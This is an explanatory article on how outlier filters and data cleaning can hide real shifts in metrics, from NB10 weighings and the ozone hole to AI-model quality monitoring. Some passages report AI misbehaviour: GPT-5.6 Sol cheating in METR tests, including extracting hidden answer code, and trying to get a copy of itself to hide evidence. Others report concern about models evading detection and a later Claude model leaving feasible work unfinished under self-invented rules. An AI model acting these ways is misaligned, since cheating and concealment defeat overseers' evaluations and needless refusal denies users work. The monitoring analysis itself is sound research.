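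| Estimate | Standard deviation (micrograms) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all 100 values | 6.47 | 576.0 | 614.8 |
| From the average moving range of 5.73 | 5.08 | 580.2 | 610.6 |
| Robust estimate that ignores time order | 4.77 | 581.1 | 609.7 |
| From the median moving range of 4.0 | 4.19 | 582.8 | 608.0 |
| Ordinary, after deleting seven values | 3.74 | 584.4 | 606.8 |

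Five of the seven deleted values are signals when the median moving range is used, and Wheeler sees at least three separate upsets in the weighing process. Another article on the same data, in Quality Digest, counts all seven as outliers, in weeks 36, 63, 85 to 88, and 94.

The last two rows of the table are close, so an analyst who deleted the seven values only to calculate the limits, and then plotted all 100, would get a similar chart. Any value outside Wheeler's limits would also be outside the slightly narrower limits calculated without the seven values. The harm comes from deleting values before anyone plots them. A live filter with cutoffs at 586 and 606 would have removed every value that could cross Wheeler's limits, as in the calculated case where the filter and the chart share limits.

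The robust estimate of 4.77 comes from a reader's comment on Wheeler's article. The reader points out that the estimate lets an analyst keep the outliers without ever asking why they occurred. Ignoring time order can also inflate the estimate. If the process had dropped by four standard deviations halfway through the baseline, the ordinary standard deviation would be 2.2 times too large, and a robust estimate that ignored order would also be far too large. The moving ranges would hardly change because only one of them spans the drop.

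#### The change after week 36

The first outlier, in week 36, may mark a lasting shift. According to Quality Digest, the weighings averaged 597.7 in weeks 1 to 35 and 594.2 in weeks 37 to 62. The difference of 3.5 micrograms is about 0.8 standard deviations. A Shewhart chart centred on the old level would take about 66 weeks on average to signal a shift of that size, and a CUSUM chart about 14.

Deleting the week 36 value would leave this shift in the data but remove the clearest clue to when it began. But the evidence that the outlier and the shift are connected is limited. The two averages differ by about 3.2 standard errors, which would be strong evidence of a shift if the break point had been chosen in advance, but is weaker because it was chosen after looking at the chart.

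Pontius took a more favourable view of the Bureau's mass measurements in general. From several sets of more than 250 values, he judged that the processes appeared to be in statistical control, with no significant departures from a normal distribution. *Chapter 6 Measurement Error* reports that the Bureau found nothing wrong with the outlying NB10 weighings. Wheeler calls outliers the most valuable part of the data because they show where to look for causes, but nobody is known to have found a cause for these.

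### When outliers distort the limits

An obvious objection to Wheeler is that some extreme values are simply mistakes, such as a digit an operator wrote down wrongly. The Bureau's own policy allowed rejection for cause, and another Bureau report gave experimenters two statistical tests for rejecting outliers. NB10 also complicates the argument because its weight should not have changed, so every outlier in the series was an error as a measurement of the weight, even though it was accurate evidence about the weighing process.

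Another reply is that faults left in the baseline can distort the limits. According to Quality Digest, this happens "only to a slight extent" on such a chart. The size of the distortion depends on how the standard deviation is estimated. In the earlier example, with five faults of six standard deviations among 100 baseline values, the ordinary standard deviation is 65% too high. If the faults are isolated, the estimate from the average moving range is about 44% too high, and the estimate from the median moving range is only about 13% too high.

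Quality Digest recommends switching to the median moving range when at least two-thirds of the moving ranges are below their average. In the NB10 data, 68 of 99 are. Even the median fails if the baseline contains too many faults. If every fourth value were an isolated fault, half of the moving ranges would involve one, and the median could become almost arbitrarily large.

The moving range can also make limits too narrow. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, as daily chatbot scores might when the same users return, the estimated standard deviation is only about 0.71 times the true one. Limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are then only 2.1 away, and about one normal day in 30 falls outside them.

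Wheeler argues that small errors in the limits matter little because limits anywhere from 2.8 to 3.2 standard deviations contain nearly all routine variation. This is reasonable for 100 weekly weighings, where the expected number of false alarms is 0.5 with the narrowest limits and 0.14 with the widest. With 10,000 conversation scores a day, the same range gives between 14 and 51 expected false alarms a day, so his argument suits short records better than busy live monitors.

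### The popular story of the ozone hole

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is often cited as a warning against automatic outlier removal. IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) gives the usual version, in which NASA had the largest collection of atmospheric data and would have found the hole first, but its software used robust statistics that suppressed the low readings. In this account, NASA went back and found those readings only after British and Japanese scientists had published.

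The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who wrote the piece, could not remember where he had first heard the story. Some colleagues he asked knew it from other sources, but none could supply any facts. A German newspaper had printed a similar account in 1987. The Week's *Joseph Farman, 1930–2013* (2013), an obituary of the British scientist who led the discovery, still said that NASA had collected the data but dismissed them.

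Pukelsheim asked NASA what had happened. Richard McPeters, the head of its ozone processing team, replied that the software never simply threw data out. He traced the myth to a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the data at the time and had given a wrong answer on the television programme NOVA.

### What the software did

The satellite instrument, called TOMS, made about 50 million ozone measurements a year. Scientists measure the total ozone above a point in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. The software flagged any value below 180 units as possibly wrong but kept it. McPeters considered this check reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

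Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give a further reason for the flag. The software calculated total ozone from the satellite's readings using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, whether or not they were real. A low value was therefore suspect both because it was rare and because the method might not work at that level.

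NASA's processing was running about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 data in mid-1984. McPeters's letter puts this in July, his later article with Bhartia in June, and Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) in August. All three agree that the team noticed a large increase in flags. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

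The low values still did not appear in the normal results until the team created new profiles, extending those for 200 and 250 units downwards so that the software could calculate lower totals. Schmidt, who had often repeated the popular story himself, calls it "mostly true, but not quite". The flag excluded the low values from the analysis, as deletion would have, but the team could see how many it excluded and could recover them.

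### The check that failed

The satellite was well past its planned lifetime of one year, so the team first suspected the instrument. They soon ruled that out and looked for ground measurements. The only Antarctic data available to them came from the Amundsen-Scott station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180.

The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths. A 1986 paper identified the station's data for October to December 1983 as erroneous and impossible to correct. But at the time, the station had a good reputation and its values looked normal, so NASA's team became cautious about its own data.

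An outlier filter would have made the same mistake, accepting the false reading of 300 units and rejecting the correct one below 180, because it tests only how unusual a value is. Comparing two measurements has a related weakness: when they disagree, people tend to trust the one that matches what they expect.

In October 1984, the South Pole station sent new data directly to NASA that agreed with the satellite results. In December, the team submitted an abstract about the low values for a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper by Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin appeared in *Nature* in May 1985, before the conference. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), Farman recalls submitting the paper on Christmas Eve 1984, so the two groups probably submitted their findings within weeks of each other.

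By Bhartia and McPeters's dates, about 14 months passed between the measurements and the abstract. The processing backlog accounted for eight of those months, and the wait for better ground data accounted for four more. The flag added days at most. If the software had deleted the low values without counting them, the team might have had no reason to look for ground data in 1984.

### Where the accounts disagree

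Farman remembered NASA's part less favourably, according to a British Library interview quoted in a reader's comment below Schmidt's article. He said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data but that "no-one was looking at it". He thought somebody should have added a message showing how much data the software had set aside that month. He also said that NASA knew of the low values by about January 1985, and he credited NASA with keeping the data.

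Farman was describing events inside another organisation. McPeters was there, but he was defending his own team and wrote six years later. The abstract is better evidence than either man's memory. Its title refers to unusually low ozone in October of both 1983 and 1984, and the team submitted it before the British paper came out, so NASA's team had found the low values before reading that paper. The abstract does not establish who noticed the flags or when. Farman was right in one sense about the first eight months or so, because nobody could examine flags in data the team had not yet processed.

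The message he suggested amounts to a count of deleted values. If 70% of the values were really flagged, a binomial limit on that count would have raised an alarm on the first day of processing.

#### An earlier map of failures

A count of flags is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) describes a case from 1978, when he worked for a NASA contractor that was reprocessing data from an older satellite. He mapped where the software had failed to produce a valid ozone value in 1970 and 1971. Some values failed because they were below a limit that he remembers as 200 units, and most of these failures were over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without resolving the matter.

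The map may have been an early sign of ozone loss, as Kleespies believes, but the same pattern could have appeared without any loss. McPeters notes that random noise affects the measurements more when the sun is low, as it is over Antarctica in spring. The map also covered only one period, so it could not show whether failures had become more common. The team in 1984 had earlier years for comparison.

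Unlike a single total, though, the map showed where the failures were. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's 10,000 daily conversations concern one topic, and a new model version gives 70% of those conversations extreme scores. The total number of flags rises from 27 to about 97, which is enough to trigger an alarm. A count for each topic would also show that 70 of the 100 conversations on that topic were flagged, so investigators would know where to start looking.

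#### The British data

The British team might have provided the missing check. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre, reporting values of around 200 units at the Halley Bay station and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. The satellite team worked at a different centre, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone forwarded his question. They add that such values would not have surprised the team, because satellites had occasionally recorded them over Antarctica since 1970. The new finding in the British paper was the long decline in ozone.

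Halley Bay's data were also missing from the international archive that NASA consulted. Farman says in the American Institute of Physics interview that his team saw little point in sending raw values that it would later correct. The team removed doubtful readings too, but it did not judge them by size alone. In spring, large changes in ozone normally came with changes in upper-air temperature. If ozone jumped and the temperature did not, the team checked the original notebooks, corrected simple copying errors and rejected readings that remained in doubt.

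Farman was also cautious about the decline. When Shanklin first showed him the falling October averages, he wanted proof that the instruments had not drifted. He became convinced in late 1984, after he and Gardiner had reworked the most reliable observations, those taken directly from the sun, and checked the instrument's test records. Both groups spent months ruling out a fault before they accepted that the change was real, and the British group had no automatic filter.

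### How often removal hides a shift

These records cannot show how often outlier removal hides a real change. Wheeler chose NB10 because it illustrates his argument, and people retell the ozone story because the discovery was important. Teams have nothing to report when they delete a hundred logging faults without harm, or when their filter hides a shift that nobody ever discovers.

Both cases can also be studied only because someone kept the extreme values. When a team destroys them, nobody can check what the filter removed, so the worst losses are the least likely to become known. Estimating how often such losses occur would require a large sample of metric streams, chosen before their outcomes were known, with every removed value kept and its cause investigated.

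## Published reports of behaviour shifts in AI systems

Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports on changes in their models' behaviour that took weeks or months to explain. None of these reports says that outlier removal hid the change. They give the sizes and shapes of the shifts, so we can calculate what a filter would have done to each one, but only by assuming metrics and filters that the companies did not describe. Only the last case, a test of an OpenAI model, includes a result that someone recalculated after discarding suspect data.

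### Faults in a small share of responses

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and early September 2025. From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

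The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The other sometimes made the software miss the most probable next token.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The team noticed a spike in complaints on August 29 but did not immediately connect it with that day's traffic change.

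#### What a filter would have done

Suppose a company scores every response, the normal model and three-sigma filter from the earlier calculations apply, and every misrouted response received an extreme score. The filter would then delete all the misrouted responses' scores, and the mean of the remaining scores would not change.

However, the number of deletions would rise. The filter normally deletes about 2.7 responses in a batch of 1,000. If 0.8% of responses were affected, it would delete those 8 and about 2.7 others, or about 10.7 in all. The three-sigma limit for a chart of deletions is 7.6, so about 84% of such batches would raise an alarm.

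Removing the filter alone would work less well. If each misrouted response scored ten standard deviations too low, the average of 1,000 scores would fall by 0.08 standard deviations. The chart's limit is 0.095, so only about 36% of batches would cross it.

Other published cases involved even smaller shares. Misrouting on Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's customers use Claude, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describe a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. They estimate that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

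A deliberate change can be even smaller. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news article about complaints that Claude sabotages its users' work, reports that Anthropic restricted some requests without telling users after launching its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The restrictions applied to work on building advanced language models. Anthropic estimates that they affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it dropped them after two days.

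The table applies the same calculation to each share. It treats every affected response or session as extreme.

| Share affected | Expected deletions per 1,000 (limit 7.6) | Expected deletions per 10,000 (limit 42.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.03% (hidden restrictions) | 3.0 | 30 |
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 4.5 | 45 |
| 0.25% (upper estimate for Codex) | 5.2 | 52 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 from August 5) | 10.7 | 107 |
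| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 162 | 1,623 |

A fault as large as the Bedrock peak would raise an alarm on about one day in 12 with 1,000 responses a day, and on about two days in three with 10,000. The hidden restrictions would be detectable only with far more responses. A million responses would normally produce 2,700 deletions, with an alarm limit of 2,856, and the restrictions would raise the expected count to about 3,000. On Google's Vertex AI platform, misrouting affected fewer than four requests in a million, too few to detect from any overall count.

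#### When the affected responses are not extreme

Assuming that every affected response was extreme favours the chart of deletions. If misrouted responses scored three standard deviations lower on average, the filter would delete only half of them. The expected number of deletions would be 6.7 per 1,000 responses, and about one batch in three would raise an alarm. If they scored one standard deviation lower, deletions would rise only from 2.7 to 2.9 per 1,000. Keeping every value would hardly help either, because the unfiltered average would fall by just 0.008 standard deviations.

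Anthropic remarked that Claude recovers from isolated mistakes, which suggests that many affected responses were close to normal. For these, using a more specific metric is better than handling outliers more carefully. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. If one English answer in 10,000 normally contains Thai or Chinese characters, a fault that adds them to 0.25% of answers raises the count from 1 to about 26 per 10,000. But a cleaning script that discards answers in the wrong language as corrupted records would keep the count at zero.

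The effect of a filter also depends on whether it removes single responses or hourly averages. If each affected response in the worst hour scored one standard deviation lower, the hourly average would fall by 0.16 standard deviations. With 10,000 responses in that hour, this fall is 16 times the normal standard deviation of an hourly average, so a filter on hourly averages would delete the whole hour.

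Excluding users with unusually low average scores could do similar damage, because it would remove the people the fault affected most. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to return there with the next one. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one misrouted message, but some had many. Stickiness also makes the number of extreme responses vary more from day to day than the binomial limits in the table allow.

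Tibo's team at first saw no sign of trouble in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics, but it found useful evidence by tracing single complaints. It changed the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. Separate tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team removed.

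The team also found that overall latency (the time users wait) had improved, even though users complained of slow tasks. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. A filter that deletes the slowest sessions would lower the average latency further and remove these sessions from the data.

### Mild changes and shorter tails

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another series of complaints to three product changes:

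| Change to Claude Code | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like broad but inconsistent degradation. As in 2025, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

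An instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for both models tested.

An outlier filter would make little difference to detecting a shift of this kind. If the chatbot's daily score fell by 3%, from 80 to 77.6, the shift would be 1.2 standard deviations. The three-sigma filter would keep 96% of the daily scores, and the CUSUM chart would take about eight days to detect the shift instead of about seven. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days, so the chart would probably have missed the shift with or without the filter.

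Ordinary noise alone can hide such a drop in a test. If a model completes 80% of an evaluation's tasks, each run would need about 3,200 independent tasks for a fall of three percentage points to equal three standard errors of the difference between two runs. Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task reduces the noise, but a small evaluation could still easily miss the change.

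#### A shift that removes outliers

On the high reasoning effort setting, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic switched to the medium setting partly to avoid these waits, although performance in its tests was slightly lower. Users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

The shift therefore shortened the tail of the latency metric. A team that had always deleted the longest times would have seen only the change in typical times. Counting those long times could have revealed that there were fewer of them, if the team's chart had a lower limit. With 10,000 responses and an expected count of 27 extreme times, the lower three-sigma limit is 11.4, so a count of 11 or fewer would raise an alarm. With 1,000 responses, the lower limit is negative, so even a count of zero would not raise one.

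The bug in idle sessions deleted earlier reasoning, which also forced the system to reprocess input it would otherwise have reused. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. Deleting high usage figures as billing errors would have removed a clue that the model was losing its earlier reasoning.

Changes in the order of a model's actions may produce no extreme values. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had moved from researching a problem first towards editing files first. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's report does not confirm all of her claims, though the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found.

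#### Work that the model does not finish

Some sessions produce no final answer to score. The same Russian article cites Anthropic's documentation for a later model, Mythos 5.2. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. An Anthropic representative suggested that Claude sometimes invents rules for itself during long tasks and then follows them too strictly.

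Whether such a change appears in a quality metric depends on how the scoring script handles unfinished sessions. Assume that finished work scores 80 on average and that unfinished work deserves a zero:

| Unfinished sessions | Average with unfinished work scored as zero | Average of finished work only |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 76.8 | 80 |
| 6% | 75.2 | 80 |
| 13% | 69.6 | 80 |

A script that drops incomplete sessions would report the same quality in all three cases. A grading model that refuses to answer leaves a similar gap in the data, but here the model being monitored causes the gap. Counting the dropped sessions separately would show the change. In 1,000 sessions, a normal rate of 4% gives an expected count of 40 and an upper limit of about 59, while the later model's rates would give between 60 and 130. The published rates come from internal tests comparing different models, so they indicate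 how large a shift could be but do not show that one occurred in live traffic.

### A habit concentrated in one group of responses

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but persistent habit in the company's models, which increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, OpenAI began checking for particular turns of phrase. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include both words. The team found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

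The metric existed only because someone had noticed a few odd answers. OpenAI did not find the levels alarming at the time, but the habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that much of it came from responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which made ChatGPT more playful. Those responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

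The shift came from training, where OpenAI had rewarded the model for sounding nerdy. The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to responses without the nerdy setting, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples.

#### Excluding the unusual group

A team might exclude the Nerdy responses from its metric as unrepresentative. Relative to the number of responses, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others, so they would look like an outlier in any comparison of settings. The remaining 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions. The measured rate would therefore be

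$$\frac{0.333}{0.975} = 0.34,$$

or 34% of the true rate. Excluding data by source is usually safer than excluding it by size, but not when a behaviour is concentrated in that source.

Excluding the Nerdy responses might still leave the rise visible on a chart of relative change. In training samples, OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy setting. If the same was true of live traffic, a rise of 175% would appear as a rise of about 175% in both groups.

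However, the smaller counts would make the chart less sensitive. OpenAI gives no daily counts, so the next table assumes a sample with 30 mentions a day, two-thirds of them in Nerdy responses.

| | Mentions before the rise | Upper limit | Mentions after a 175% rise | Mentions after a 52% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 30 | 46.4 | 82.5 | 45.6 |
| Without Nerdy responses | 10 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 15.2 |

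The larger rise would probably raise an alarm on the first day in either case. After the smaller rise, the chart would raise an alarm on about 44% of days if it included all the responses, and on about 14% if it excluded the Nerdy ones. Excluding them would therefore increase the average delay from about two days to about seven. These figures assume that the concentration OpenAI measured for "goblin" during the GPT-5.4 investigation also applied earlier and to other words.

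A filter based on quartiles would hide the habit. If more than three-quarters of responses never mention a goblin, both quartiles are zero, and so are the interquartile range and the box-plot fences. The filter would then delete every response that contains the word, and the measured rate would be zero both before and after the rise. The same happens with any normally rare behaviour, such as stray characters or refusals, if the filter works on counts for single responses.

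#### When the group disappears

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version built for longer reasoning. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

A single chart of the overall rate could hide such a rebound. If the former Nerdy responses became like all the others, the overall rate would fall to 34% of its old level. The habit could then become 2.9 times as common before the overall rate returned to its old level. Separate charts for each setting would avoid this problem, as would a new baseline after the Nerdy setting ended.

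Someone would still have to read the responses. OpenAI found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Discarded runs in a capability test

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published three estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differed only in how METR treated suspected cheating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

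METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each of more than 100 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon.

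GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended heavily on what happened to those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
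|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

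Discarding runs in which a model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the other runs. That may be false, because the model may have cheated when it could not find an honest solution. If ten runs on long tasks include four honest successes, two honest failures and four cases of cheating, the success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 80% when it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) when the cheating runs are discarded.

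Discarding the cheating runs removed the most data from long tasks, where METR already had the least. Several informative long tasks were left with no results, so the curve at those lengths depended more on the remaining tasks. The upper end of the confidence interval was then almost 900 times the lower end, compared with eight times under the standard method.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original trend as a doubling every four months. At that pace, models would take almost 11 months to go from 11.3 hours to 71 hours, and more than 18 months to reach 270 hours. The effect of a choice about suspect runs could therefore be mistaken for a year or more of progress.

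This test ran one model on a fixed set of tasks rather than monitoring a live metric over time. It has no moment of change, so it cannot show how long a control chart would take to signal one. It does show that removing suspect results can change a published metric several-fold, even when they are removed because of what caused them rather than how large they are.

METR's usual procedure keeps more of the evidence. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check each flagged run before changing its score. Runs confirmed as cheating stay in the data as failures. The number of these runs is also a measure of the model's behaviour, but a chart of time horizons alone would not show it.

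METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. More long tasks provide more data at the upper end of the curve, but if a model cheats in every run of a task and those runs are discarded, that task still has no data.

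## Controlled tests of monitors on AI outputs

In a controlled test, researchers plant a change at a known time, then count how often a monitor detects it and how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The most direct evidence would come from running the same detector twice on the same stream of AI outputs, once with outliers removed and once without removing them. A search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no such test.

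Two papers come close to testing this by removing outliers from measurements of language models, but neither monitors a live metric. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares models' accuracy before and after filtering out responses that stopped early or repeated themselves. For most models, the difference is less than 1%. But an average over a whole test can hide a change over time. If a chatbot began to repeat itself more often, this filter would remove the responses that showed the change.

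*STABLE* (2025) measures how far a language model drifts from its original version as it learns new tasks. It compares the probabilities the two versions give to each token and excludes values more than five standard deviations from the median. This rule and a separate one for rejected updates together remove up to three of 12 runs at each step. The extreme values usually come from tokens to which the original model gave almost no probability. If the original gives a token a probability of one in a million and the new version gives it one in ten, that token alone adds 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15, to the measured drift. Excluding such values makes the average more stable but discards some of the largest changes.

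### Monitoring a long conversation

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tests whether standard detectors flag when a model starts to fail during a conversation. In the main experiment, each conversation has 100 turns. At each turn, the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks a question about the current state. A program calculates the correct answer, so every reply has an exact accuracy score.

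Şenol ran 30 conversations with each of three models. Question difficulty stayed constant in 12 and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18, with the first change at turn 34 or 51. Each conversation had two versions. In one, the model saw the full transcript, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the current message and a correct summary of the state.

#### A decline that starts before the baseline

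With the full transcript, accuracy averaged about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards, even when the questions did not get harder. With the summary, it averaged between 0.65 and 0.71 over turns 21 to 100.

Because the decline began at turn 1, these conversations had no normal behaviour to use as a baseline. Şenol wanted at most 5% of the unchanged conversations to trigger an alarm, but in most configurations no accuracy threshold achieved this. Monitors of other metrics detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes. Removing outliers from the baseline would not have helped, because screening rules assume that most of the baseline is good.

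The other metrics also changed much less than accuracy. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full transcript:

| Metric | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (agreement between repeated answers) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (lack of contradictions between reasoning steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability (similarity of repeated explanations) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

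A model with the wrong stock count can reason consistently from it and give the same wrong answer each time. The tested model's explanations became more alike as it failed, so keeping every outlier in the stability scores would not have revealed the problem.

#### Detecting the scheduled changes

The versions with a correct summary avoid the early collapse, so they are a better test of the detectors. Şenol developed the monitoring rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM chart of average accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma.

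A threshold rule on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of 18 changed conversations with Llama (61%) and 6 of 12 unchanged ones (50%), so an alarm was weak evidence that anything had changed. The rule worked better for Gemma, raising an alarm in 16 of 18 changed conversations (89%) and 3 of 12 unchanged ones (25%), but the false-alarm rate was still five times the 5% target.

Part of the poor result came from the monitor's design, because it needed 20 values for its first average and then skipped the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. Şenol later tried a CUSUM chart of single values, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. For Llama, it detected 14 of 18 changes in accuracy but gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations. On coherence, which an operator can measure without knowing the right answers, it detected 5 of 18 changes for Llama and 8 of 18 for Gemma.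 Şenol designed this chart after seeing the first results, so it needs testing on new conversations.

#### Missing values

The main monitor averages the last 20 values it has received. It skips missing values, so when one is missing, the average covers more than 20 turns. An outlier filter that deletes values would have the same effect.

Under the normal model from the earlier calculations, if a metric shifts by three standard deviations, the average of the last 20 values would move by 1.5 standard deviations after 10 turns. A filter at ±3 standard deviations would let only half of the new values into the window, and those would average 2.2 instead of 3. The same movement would then take about 27 turns, leaving about 6 before the 33-turn limit.

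A filter based on quartiles would distort the right-or-wrong accuracy scores more, as it would the goblin counts. With the summary, the models answered 82% to 86% of the easy questions correctly after turn 20, so the filter would delete every wrong answer and raise the average score to 1.

Data can also go missing without an outlier filter. Şenol treated replies cut off at 2,048 tokens as missing. If a model began writing far too much, this monitor would receive fewer values and react more slowly.

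#### How much one conversation can reveal

A single conversation may be too short for reliable detection. Suppose a monitor averages the last $W$ right-or-wrong scores from each of $m$ conversations. If accuracy is $p_0$ before a change and $p_1$ after it, the smallest drop the monitor can reliably detect is approximately

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

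Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability, $\beta$ is the chance of detection, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. The table uses a starting accuracy of 0.8, a window of 20, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The last column comes from Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors.

| Conversations pooled | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks | Smallest drop in simulations |
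|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes reduced accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, too little for a monitor to detect reliably from one conversation. When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, a CUSUM chart detected all three types of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two pooled streams without a change, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Even when neither of two streams raises an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

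Comparing filtered and unfiltered monitoring would also require more data than this experiment provides. To distinguish a 60% detection rate from an 80% one, researchers would need about 80 changed streams in each group, or fewer if they ran both monitors on the same streams. Şenol has published the prompts and analysis code, so others could add a filter and repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

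### Betting that something has changed

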